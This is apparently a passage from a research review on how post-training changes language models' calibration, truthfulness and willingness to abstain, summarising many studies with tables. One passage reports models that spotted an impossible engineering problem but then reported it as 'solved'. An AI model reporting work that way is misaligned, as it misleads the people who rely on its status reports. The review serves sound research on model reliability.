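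A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This model is right 71% of the time overall, so if it gave every answer 71% confidence, its ECE would be zero. Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which penalizes such uninformative confidence.

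Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted, and that calibration improved with size. Larger models were also better at judging their own answers. To test this, the researchers showed a model an answer it had proposed, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the word "True", called P(True).

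OpenAI found the same good calibration in the base version of GPT-4, with an ECE of 0.007 on part of MMLU, but post-training raised it to 0.074. In a more recent test on the whole of MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their finished versions:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, finished | ECE, base | ECE, finished |
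|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised accuracy but worsened calibration in every case, and the Brier score worsened for all six models. Among post-trained models, the larger one in each family was better calibrated, as Kadavath and colleagues' result would suggest, but the larger Gemma base model was worse calibrated than the smaller one. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), an early comparison of two post-trained models, also found the stronger one better calibrated. GPT-4 was right on 93% of answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right on only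 55% of answers with similar probabilities.

The chat format accounts for a small part of the change. The finished models' average ECE was 0.220 with the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's and 0.193 without them, compared with 0.062 for the base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the finished models' confidence in an answer, measured by P(True), averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own than when it came from the user.

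### Why rewards make models overconfident

Pretraining and reinforcement learning favour different probabilities. Suppose that on a certain kind of question answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. In pretraining, the model fits such text best when it assigns A a probability of 70%. In reinforcement learning, if each right answer earns a reward of 1, a model that picks A 70% of the time earns 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, on average. A model that always picks A earns 0.70, so the reward favours giving A a probability of 100%.

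The KL penalty limits this effect. If the average rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, then under the formula for ideal RLHF the probability of A rises from 70% to 84% when β is 0.5, and to 99% when β is 0.1. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model is overconfident even though the reward was for correctness.

Rewards based on human preferences can make this worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models tend to give confident responses higher scores, whether or not those responses are correct.

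RLHF is not the only cause of poor calibration. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured OLMo 2's calibration on TriviaQA after each post-training stage and found that the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints were all worse calibrated than the base model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the problem persists because developers optimize accuracy and generally do not measure calibration.

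### Temperature and stated confidence

If overconfidence comes from sharpened probabilities, flattening them should help. Temperature scaling does this by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 2.5, an option with a probability of 97% drops to about 68% if the three other options have 1% each. Kadavath and colleagues found that using T = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an RLHF model on several tests.

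Choosing a temperature usually requires questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) avoids this by choosing the temperature that best matches a post-trained model's confidence to that of a base model. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT and DPO, ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.252 to 0.054. The method also reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070, using another company's base model, Google's Gemma 3 12B.

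Adjusting the temperature can restore calibration, which shows that post-training leaves much of the information about uncertainty intact. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models' internal activity. But temperature never changes which answer is most likely for a given question, so adjusting it cannot correct a wrong answer. It also works only if the probabilities still differ from one another. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%.

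Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that chatbots' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, in many cases with about half the error. Tan and colleagues' results allow a newer check. They tested finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B on MMLU and four sets of questions with free-form answers. These are the averages over all 15 combinations:

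| Source of the confidence | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| The finished model's token probabilities | 0.37 |
| The finished model's P(True) | 0.37 |
| The finished model's stated confidence | 0.29 |
| The base model's probabilities for the same answer | 0.16 |
| Temperature scaling, using known answers | 0.09 |

Stated confidence beat token probabilities in 13 of the 15 combinations, so Tian and colleagues' finding still holds for these models, but the improvement is modest. Part of the large error for token probabilities arises because Tan and colleagues average the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and the later tokens in a name are often easy to predict. If a model gives "Wout" a probability of 40% and then "Weghorst" 98%, the average is 69%, but the probability of the whole name is only 39%. The base model's scores have the same problem.

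Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got the opposite result on MMLU. Their six finished models had an average ECE of 0.61 for stated percentages, against 0.22 for token probabilities. They asked for a separate percentage for each of the four options. A model that gives every option 86% will have an ECE of 0.61, because only a quarter of the options are right. Token probabilities have an advantage here because raising one option's probability lowers the others. Stated confidence therefore seems more useful for a model's own free-form answer than for judging options one at a time.

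### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. A model may have learned both the misconception and the correction from its training text, so its score can change without any change in its knowledge.

RLHF has often raised TruthfulQA scores. The largest InstructGPT model gave true answers 71% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3. The smallest scored 30%, compared with 31% for its GPT-3 counterpart. Bai and colleagues also found that the benefit grew with model size. OpenAI reported a large gain for GPT-4 but did not check whether the RLHF data included TruthfulQA questions.

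The 2024 paper *More RLHF, More Trust?* found the reverse. It applied RLHF to open models of up to about 7 billion parameters, using preference data released by Bai and colleagues, and truthfulness fell by about 25% on average. Small model size may be part of the reason, but Tülu 3 8B is not much larger, and DPO raised its TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.1. The preference data probably matters too, since Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty and expected other techniques to improve it more effectively.

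DPO did not improve Tülu 3's recall of obscure facts, which PopQA measures. At 70 billion parameters, it raised the model's TruthfulQA score by 12 points but lowered its PopQA score by 2. A developer who used TruthfulQA to measure knowledge would mistakenly conclude that the model had learned a great deal.

Some of the gain in truthfulness can also come from giving less information. Ouyang and colleagues took the largest model they had trained with RLHF without mixing in pretraining text, and told it to reply "I have no comment" if it was unsure. Of its answers, 94% were true, but only 59% were both true and informative.

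### Fewer different answers

Kirk and colleagues compared models after SFT and after RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike their training data, but their responses to the same prompt varied much less. This lower variety can look like a loss of knowledge when a test samples only one answer to each question.

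Suppose a base model is asked for a date and gives one wrong date a probability of 50%, the right date 30% and four other dates 5% each. Sharpening the distribution by an amount that a temperature of 2.5 would reverse raises the wrong date to 77% and lowers the right date to 22% and the other four to 1% combined. If the right date had started at 50% and the wrong one at 30%, the right date would have risen to 77% instead.

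On a test of obscure facts, the right answer may seldom be the one the model finds most likely. If this is so for nine questions in ten, and the model is sampled once per question, sharpening lowers its expected score from 32% to 27%, even though every answer keeps its rank. A tester who always took the most likely answer would score 10% both before and after sharpening. A tester who drew ten samples for each of the nine harder questions would find the right date at least once 97% of the time before sharpening and 91% after.

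The PopQA scores for Olmo 3 come from one sampled answer per question, so sharpening could explain part of their fall after reinforcement learning. Comparing the most likely answers, or many samples per question, from the checkpoints before and after that stage would test this. If right answers became less common relative to wrong ones even after correcting for sharpening, that would be better evidence of a real loss of knowledge.

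A model can solve more problems even as its outputs become less varied. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO made the 7B Think model's outputs less varied than SFT alone did, but the DPO model solved more AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts.

Repeating one prompt can also understate how much a finished model's answers vary. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. Sampling several wordings would therefore better show what the chat model can state, and how unsure it is, than sampling one wording many times.

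## The same model before and after post-training: answering or declining

Post-training tends to make a model overconfident in its answers, and it can also change whether the model answers at all. Two large studies seem to conflict on the direction of that change. Zhou and colleagues found that post-trained models avoid fewer questions than their base models and give more wrong answers instead. Kirichenko and colleagues, who built AbstentionBench, found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly make a model more likely to decline an unanswerable question. The two groups defined declining differently and asked very different questions.

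### From avoidance to wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models on five tasks. The models, released between 2020 and 2023, were ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the research collaboration BigScience.

| Task | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24427 and 7120 | 3,142 |
| Anagrams | Rearrange "ngiotuq" into a word | 1,570 |
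| Cities | Name the largest city within 98 km of Altea | 2,341 |
| Science | Pick the missing reagents in a chemical reaction | 1,544 |
| Transformations | Extract the domain from an email address | 730 |

Only the city and science tasks depend heavily on stored facts. The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and websites. They used no system prompt, so the models had no instruction to decline if they were unsure. A program classified the roughly 4.2 million responses as correct, wrong or avoidant.

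The study's main measure of recklessness is

wrong / (wrong + avoidant)

which is the hallucination rate with avoidance in place of declining.

To separate the effects of size and post-training, Zhou and colleagues compared nine base models with their post-trained versions. Six pairs were BLOOM models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and three were Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion. Both models in a pair had the same pretraining, and in the BLOOM pairs, fine-tuning added at most 2.4% to the number of training tokens.

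The post-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Larger base models also avoided fewer questions than smaller ones. They gave more correct answers but also considerably more wrong ones, so wrong answers made up a larger share of their failures. In the GPT series, avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, an RLHF model from 2022. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4.

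Zhou and colleagues partly blame developers who wanted models that are "never evasive" and who penalized hedging. That may explain the effect in the GPT models, but not in the BLOOM pairs, which had no training on human preferences. Teaching a model to respond to instructions with an answer may be enough to produce the effect.

The models made more errors as questions got harder, but most did not avoid hard questions more often than easy ones, so their caution did not match their limits. The researchers rated difficulty by how often people expected to fail, using features such as the number of letters in an anagram. Only a few models showed even a weak link between difficulty and avoidance, including the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science. No level of difficulty was low enough for the models to be reliable. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium and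 high difficulty, and it still failed some easy ones.

Wrong answers do less harm if users notice them. In a separate study, people read questions with models' responses and judged each response correct, wrong or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They seldom accepted wrong answers as correct on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On the other tasks, Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which people reliably caught the errors. Most participants were not experts, and a chemist might have done better on the chemistry questions, but people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well.

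### What base models do instead of answering

Zhou and colleagues report that when the base models avoided a question, they tended to produce off-topic text, so these results do not show that post-training made the models less cautious. After post-training, more of the remaining avoidant responses were statements that the model did not know the answer or could not do the task. The researchers call this a positive trend, but they found it inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

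A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose a base model and its post-trained version each face the same 100 questions:

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong | 30 | 50 |
| Off-topic text | 48 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong / (wrong + all avoidance) | 38% | 83% |
| Wrong / (wrong + "I don't know") | 94% | 83% |

By the study's measure, post-training has made this model far more reckless. If we ignore the off-topic text, though, the model has become somewhat more cautious, since it now admits ignorance in one failure out of six. Zhou and colleagues published their models' responses, so other researchers could calculate this second measure for the real pairs.

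Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, raise a more general form of this objection. Pretraining teaches a model to match text, and the model was never meant to be correct. It is equally doubtful that a base model has "avoided" a question when it drifts off the subject. Some of that drift hid ability, because GPT-3 davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, and the LLaMA base models could do certain easy tasks only when the wording happened to suit the models.

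The objection changes what we can conclude from the study about caution, but not about risk to users. Off-topic text is useless, but few people would act on it, so it is less dangerous than a plausible wrong answer. The post-trained models gave more plausible wrong answers.

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why larger base models give more wrong answers. They had models continue lists that had more places than there were true answers. One list was supposed to contain 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five, so a model had to repeat colours or make some up to fill it. The researchers wrote 95 such prompts about well-known facts and tried them on several model families. The cleanest comparison is within Pythia, a set of base models in eight sizes, all trained on the same text.

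The smallest Pythia models mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones repeated fewer answers and listed more correct and more invented ones. The 6.9-billion-parameter model changed in the same way during training, mainly repeating facts after 2 to 4 billion tokens and later producing more correct and more invented ones. Instruction-tuned models also repeated less and invented more than their base versions, although they were more likely to end the list early.

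Another set of prompts was about fictitious people, such as a manga artist, so any answer would be false. None of the models declined to answer, and the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to more than 30% in larger ones.

A model that repeats "blue" is no more cautious than one that adds "purple". A model needs some knowledge of what colours are to make up a wrong one, so a small model may give few wrong answers partly because it cannot produce plausible ones. This would explain much of the trend that Zhou and colleagues found among base models, even if the models were equally cautious. It also fits the order in which models typically listed their answers, with correct ones first, then invented ones, and finally repetitions, as if the models had run out of plausible guesses.

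The list prompts made models unusually likely to invent answers, but the trends persisted when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number 25 from the prompt. They then encouraged the models to stop when they ran out of facts, by instructing the chat models to do so and showing the base models three examples of lists that ended and were followed by a new topic. Pythia and OLMo models changed little. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models often did stop, which suggests that they had some usable information about where their knowledge ended. The share of invented answers still rose with size. Ivgi and colleagues did not study preference training separately, and their Llama 2 chat models had undergone both RLHF and instruction tuning.

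### Questions that nobody could answer

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They tested 20 models and mainly report abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Most models seldom abstained on answerable questions, so high recall did not simply mean that a model declined everything.

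Several of the models descend from the same base models, which makes it possible to compare sizes and training stages. These are their average recalls:

| Parameters | Base model (Llama 3.1) | Tülu 3 after SFT | Tülu 3 after DPO | Tülu 3 after RLVR | Meta's finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 44% | 43% | 53% | 51% | 66% |
| 70 billion | 49% | 57% | 67% | 66% | 64% |
| 405 billion | – | – | – | – | 68% |

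Among Meta's finished models, a fiftyfold increase in size made almost no difference to abstention. But at every stage of Tülu 3's post-training, the 70-billion-parameter version's recall was 14 or 15 points higher than the 8-billion version's. Size may therefore help under one training recipe and not under another, and Kirichenko and colleagues' figures do not support their general conclusion that scale hardly affects abstention.

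*SAGE-QA* (2026) gives a similar example from SQuAD 2.0, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench. The model must answer from a short passage or recognize that the passage lacks the answer. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered almost the same number of 10,000 questions correctly, but the 70B model correctly declined 327 more.

The post-training recipe matters at least as much as model size. From the same 8-billion-parameter base model, Meta's post-training produced a model with 66% recall, while Tülu 3's produced one with only 51%. Both recipes included SFT and DPO, which Meta applied in several rounds, so knowing the names of the stages helps little in predicting how a model will behave.

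In Tülu 3, SFT and DPO raised recall for most kinds of unanswerable question, but SFT sharply lowered it for questions that lacked necessary context, such as a sum with a missing number. Those questions make up 12 of the 30 sets and subsets in the benchmark, which helps explain why the 8-billion-parameter model's average did not rise after SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3's training data contained few prompts of this type. If an SFT dataset almost always pairs problems with solutions, a model may learn to give a solution even when a problem can't be solved.

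The training data probably contributed to the gains too. Tülu 3's post-training included the training portion of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. Seven of the benchmark's sets come from CoCoNot's test portion, so some of the improvement may reflect training on similar questions. Still, Muhamed and colleagues found that DPO also made OLMo 2 models better at declining when their documents were flawed, so the benefit is not confined to this benchmark.

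RLVR lowered Tülu 3's average recall by only one or two points, in a single training run at each size. On its own, this is weak evidence that RLVR makes models less cautious. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) finds that in the later OLMo 3 7B Instruct, DPO led to more supported claims and more abstentions than SFT. The RLVR checkpoint then had a higher share of supported claims. That share measures accuracy in longer texts, not abstention, but the increase shows that RLVR need not make a model less reliable.

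### Reasoning training

Models that reason at length before answering showed a much larger fall. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the instruction-tuned models from which they were made:

| Starting model | Reasoning model | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | s1.1 | 71% | 43% |

The paper gives the average fall as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points, or about a third of the models' original recall. Both models became more accurate on answerable questions. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects for which developers train reasoning models. In one typical failure, s1.1 made up the missing information in a problem and then solved it.

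Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another. The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision, so the models could recognize at least some of the questions that they should have declined but normally answered.

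Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers pushes models to give definite ones. These two models don't test that idea directly, because they learned by imitating other models' reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of their own. They may have copied the habit of answering definitely from a teacher model that was rewarded for it, or the examples they imitated may have included too few unanswerable problems. The test could also have contributed, since it inserted the words "Final Answer" after s1.1's reasoning. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also notes that the average comes from only two pairs of models. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

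### How good the judge is

All of these figures depend on a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which classified each response as an abstention or not. To test it, Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand and used half of them to refine its instructions. On the other half, about 150 responses, its labels matched the human ones 88% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

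The judge identified 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the responses it counted as abstentions were correctly labelled. These figures and the judge's accuracy imply that it wrongly counted about 9% of the other responses as abstentions. If its error rates were the same for every model, a true difference of 20 points in recall would appear as about 15, so the large fall measured after reasoning training would be an underestimate.

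The error rates may well differ between models, however. The labelled responses used to check the judge came only from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the general-knowledge datasets, so they do not cover base models, reasoning models or mathematics. The judge could label a base model's response uncertain because it rambles through several possible answers, even if it expresses no doubt. The judge's input also included a label stating whether the model should have abstained, which could have influenced its decisions in unclear cases. These problems alone are unlikely to explain differences of 20 points, but they could explain the drop of one or two points after RLVR.

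### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies conflict partly because the first counts off-topic text as avoidance, while the second does not count it as abstention. In both studies, explicit admissions of ignorance became more common after post-training, although the trend was uneven in the first.

The questions also test different abilities. Every question in the first study has an answer, so whether a model should decline depends on what that model can do. A model needs to predict its own failure to have a good reason for declining a 20-letter anagram. In AbstentionBench, the reason to decline is nearly always in the question itself. A model can learn that nobody knows who will win a future election, or that a dose depends on body weight, without being able to tell which capitals or chemical reactions it has memorized. The exceptions are questions about recent events, where a model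 has to recognize that its information may be out of date.

The models in AbstentionBench are also newer, and developers had begun to include examples of abstention in their training data. This seems to matter less, because one of the models, Llama 3.1 405B, showed both behaviours. It abstained on 68% of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions, but an online supplement to Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' paper shows it giving wrong answers to an addition, an anagram and a transformation from the hardest 1% of their questions. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini sometimes worked on such questions for more than 100 seconds and then answered wrongly. The examples are hand-picked and so cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that a model can be fairly good at spotting defective questions and still attempt tasks that are beyond it.

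Training a model to object to bad questions may therefore do little to make it admit gaps in its knowledge. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes a more direct way to make a model admit these gaps. The model replies "I don't know" when a separate estimate of confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80%, and answers otherwise. Moros-Daval, who also worked on the original study, wants to judge such rules partly by how difficult people find the questions, so that users can rely on the model for easy ones.

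### Models of 2026

Outsiders cannot repeat the paired comparison on the leading chatbots because they lack the base versions. But they can test whether the finished models still answer questions they should decline, and whether reasoning still makes this worse.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to reasoning models, using six pairs of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a test of school mathematics with missing information, and warned the models that a question might be incomplete. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining overall, mainly because of four of the six pairs.

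That result agrees with AbstentionBench, though the gap between answering and abstaining can also widen because reasoning makes a model better at answering. The reasoning models also abstained less accurately than 83 people who judged a small sample of the questions. The models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to establish that information was missing, but they continued anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same gap between detecting missing information and abstaining, and reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete questions.

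Turning on reasoning can also make the same product decline less often. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash without documents to consult declined 45.0% of unanswerable questions with its thinking mode off and 6.7% with it on. With retrieved documents, the rates were 87.7% and 73.7%.

The newest models do much better on some tests. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each made impossible by changing one detail, such as setting a load greater than the beam could bear. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, but a model could report "cannot solve" at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 of the 30, Opus 5 rejected 23, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all of them. Skill at solving valid problems did not determine how many impossible ones a model rejected. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25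 valid problems and rejected 28 impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

Three recent Claude models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 attempts. In all 12, the model pointed out the flaw, but in 11 it then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". Yang and Wang count these as failures because software that read only the status would miss the warning. AbstentionBench's judge is instructed to accept a response that corrects a false premise and then answers, so it would probably count most of them as abstentions. The models' combined success rate is 87% by Yang and Wang's definition and would probably be nearly 100% by AbstentionBench's.

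Yang and Wang also retested four models, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, and three of the four solved fewer valid ones.

Results on one kind of unanswerable question are still a poor guide to results on another. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall in AbstentionBench, but in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) it gave an "I don't know" response to only 23.7% of 97 questions that the available documents did not answer, compared with 79.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. On SQuAD 2.0, leading models in *SAGE-QA* wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 29% to 51% for open-weight models without special fine-tuning.

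Some current models often decline to answer but aren't much better at choosing when to do so. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63.0% for GPT-6 Astra, with Claude models between 36% and 49%. The researchers then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, which made abstaining the only right response. Abstention rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

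## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data or the reward

Comparing checkpoints shows the effect of a whole training stage, but not which part of the stage caused it. Several groups have therefore repeated a stage of post-training while varying one factor, such as the share of unfamiliar facts in the examples or the reward for answering "I don't know". Most used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or rewards based on known answers. Only *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on RLHF, in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences.

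### Training on facts the model does not know

SFT examples often contain facts that the base model never learned. Researchers had long suspected that training on such examples teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. The questions came from Wikidata and covered 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is or who founded an organization.

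They first had to find out which facts the model knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four grades:

| Grade | Rule | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind |
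| Maybe known | The most likely answer is sometimes right | 23% | The capital of Toledo District |
| Weakly known | Only random samples are ever right | 17% | Scott McGrew's line of work |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | Where Benedict is located |

The lowest grade seems accurate. Whatever the training data, the fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

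Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known facts first. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples made little difference to accuracy.

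After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen. When half of the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Long training on the known facts alone did little damage, so the number of passes was not the cause in itself. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a fitted equation:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

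K is the number of known examples the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. The effect was weaker for seven kinds of fact that were not in the training data, with coefficients of 3.2 for K and −3.0 for U.

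These models answered every question, so the extra errors reflect a reduced ability to state facts that the base model could state, not a loss of caution. A version trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known questions correctly at its peak, but 55.8% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned to give answers that its knowledge does not support. Training may also have overwritten some facts or made them harder to retrieve. The damage to other kinds of fact is consistent with both explanations.

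SFT could also make stored facts easier to use. Models trained only on highly known facts answered 60.1% of the "maybe known" questions correctly. Training on "maybe known" facts instead raised this to 69.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the highly known ones. Gekhman and colleagues say Meta took such findings into account when fine-tuning Llama 3, by matching the examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

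In a last experiment, they kept the unknown questions in the training data but replaced the answers with "I don't know". These are the results at peak accuracy, as shares of all test questions:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The new labels reduced wrong answers by about 35 percentage points and correct answers by about 7. They also kept long training from lowering the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted. That accuracy was 61.8% both at the model's peak and after 50 passes, although the model attempted slightly fewer questions after 50 passes. The study used one model and no preference training, so it does not show how unknown facts in preference data would affect a model.

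### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why the labels matter so much. A model that does not know the answers to some training questions can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of answer usually goes with them. It later gives the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

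One experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject, the closer the model came to giving B and C a probability of 50% each. A model trained with all the answers spread evenly moved towards 25% for each letter.

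They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of TriviaQA:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, it declined more often as questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers attached to random questions, it declined about equally often whether or not the question was familiar.

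The third version, a control, shows that examples of declining make a model selectively cautious only if they are paired with questions the model cannot answer. A developer who copies "I don't know" examples from another model's training set may therefore get a model that declines the wrong questions.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, it increasingly declined them, which scores higher on average than guessing when the chance of being right is below 60%. In all these tests the new questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the results do not show whether the caution would extend to other subjects.

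Reward models also have default predictions for unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct, and if they were all wrong, it tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as wrong. The first kind of reward model is dangerous because it rewards the language model for claims whose accuracy the reward model can't assess.

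To measure the damage, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries. An automatic fact-checker scored each text, adding 2 points for every true statement and subtracting 3 for every false one, and two reward models were trained to predict these scores. One was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which can include true statements about things Llama 2 has never learned. The other was trained on Llama 2's own texts, where those on unfamiliar subjects mostly contained errors and scored low.

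| Training | True statements, biographies | True statements, plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama 2's own texts | 64% | 80% |

The model in the last row made at least as many true statements as the SFT model, so its improvement did not come from leaving out true information. When the prompt asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model in the last row described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right.

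The method is structured like RLHF, but its reward models learned from fact-checks instead of human preferences. The result is still relevant because preference data often contain answers written by other models, as Olmo 3's do.

### Reward models that favour confidence

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models have a second flaw, rewarding confidence itself. They took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. When two copies of a response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high stated confidence (7 to 10) than to the one with low stated confidence (0 to 3), even when the response was the worse one of its pair.

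They also compared two open models before and after preference training, one with RLHF and one with DPO, on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA. The SFT versions used a range of confidence scores. After preference training, the models mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

This evidence is about reward models, so it does not directly show that human raters prefer confidence. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data seldom contain confidence scores. The reward models may have learned to rate a confident tone highly and generalized this to high confidence scores.

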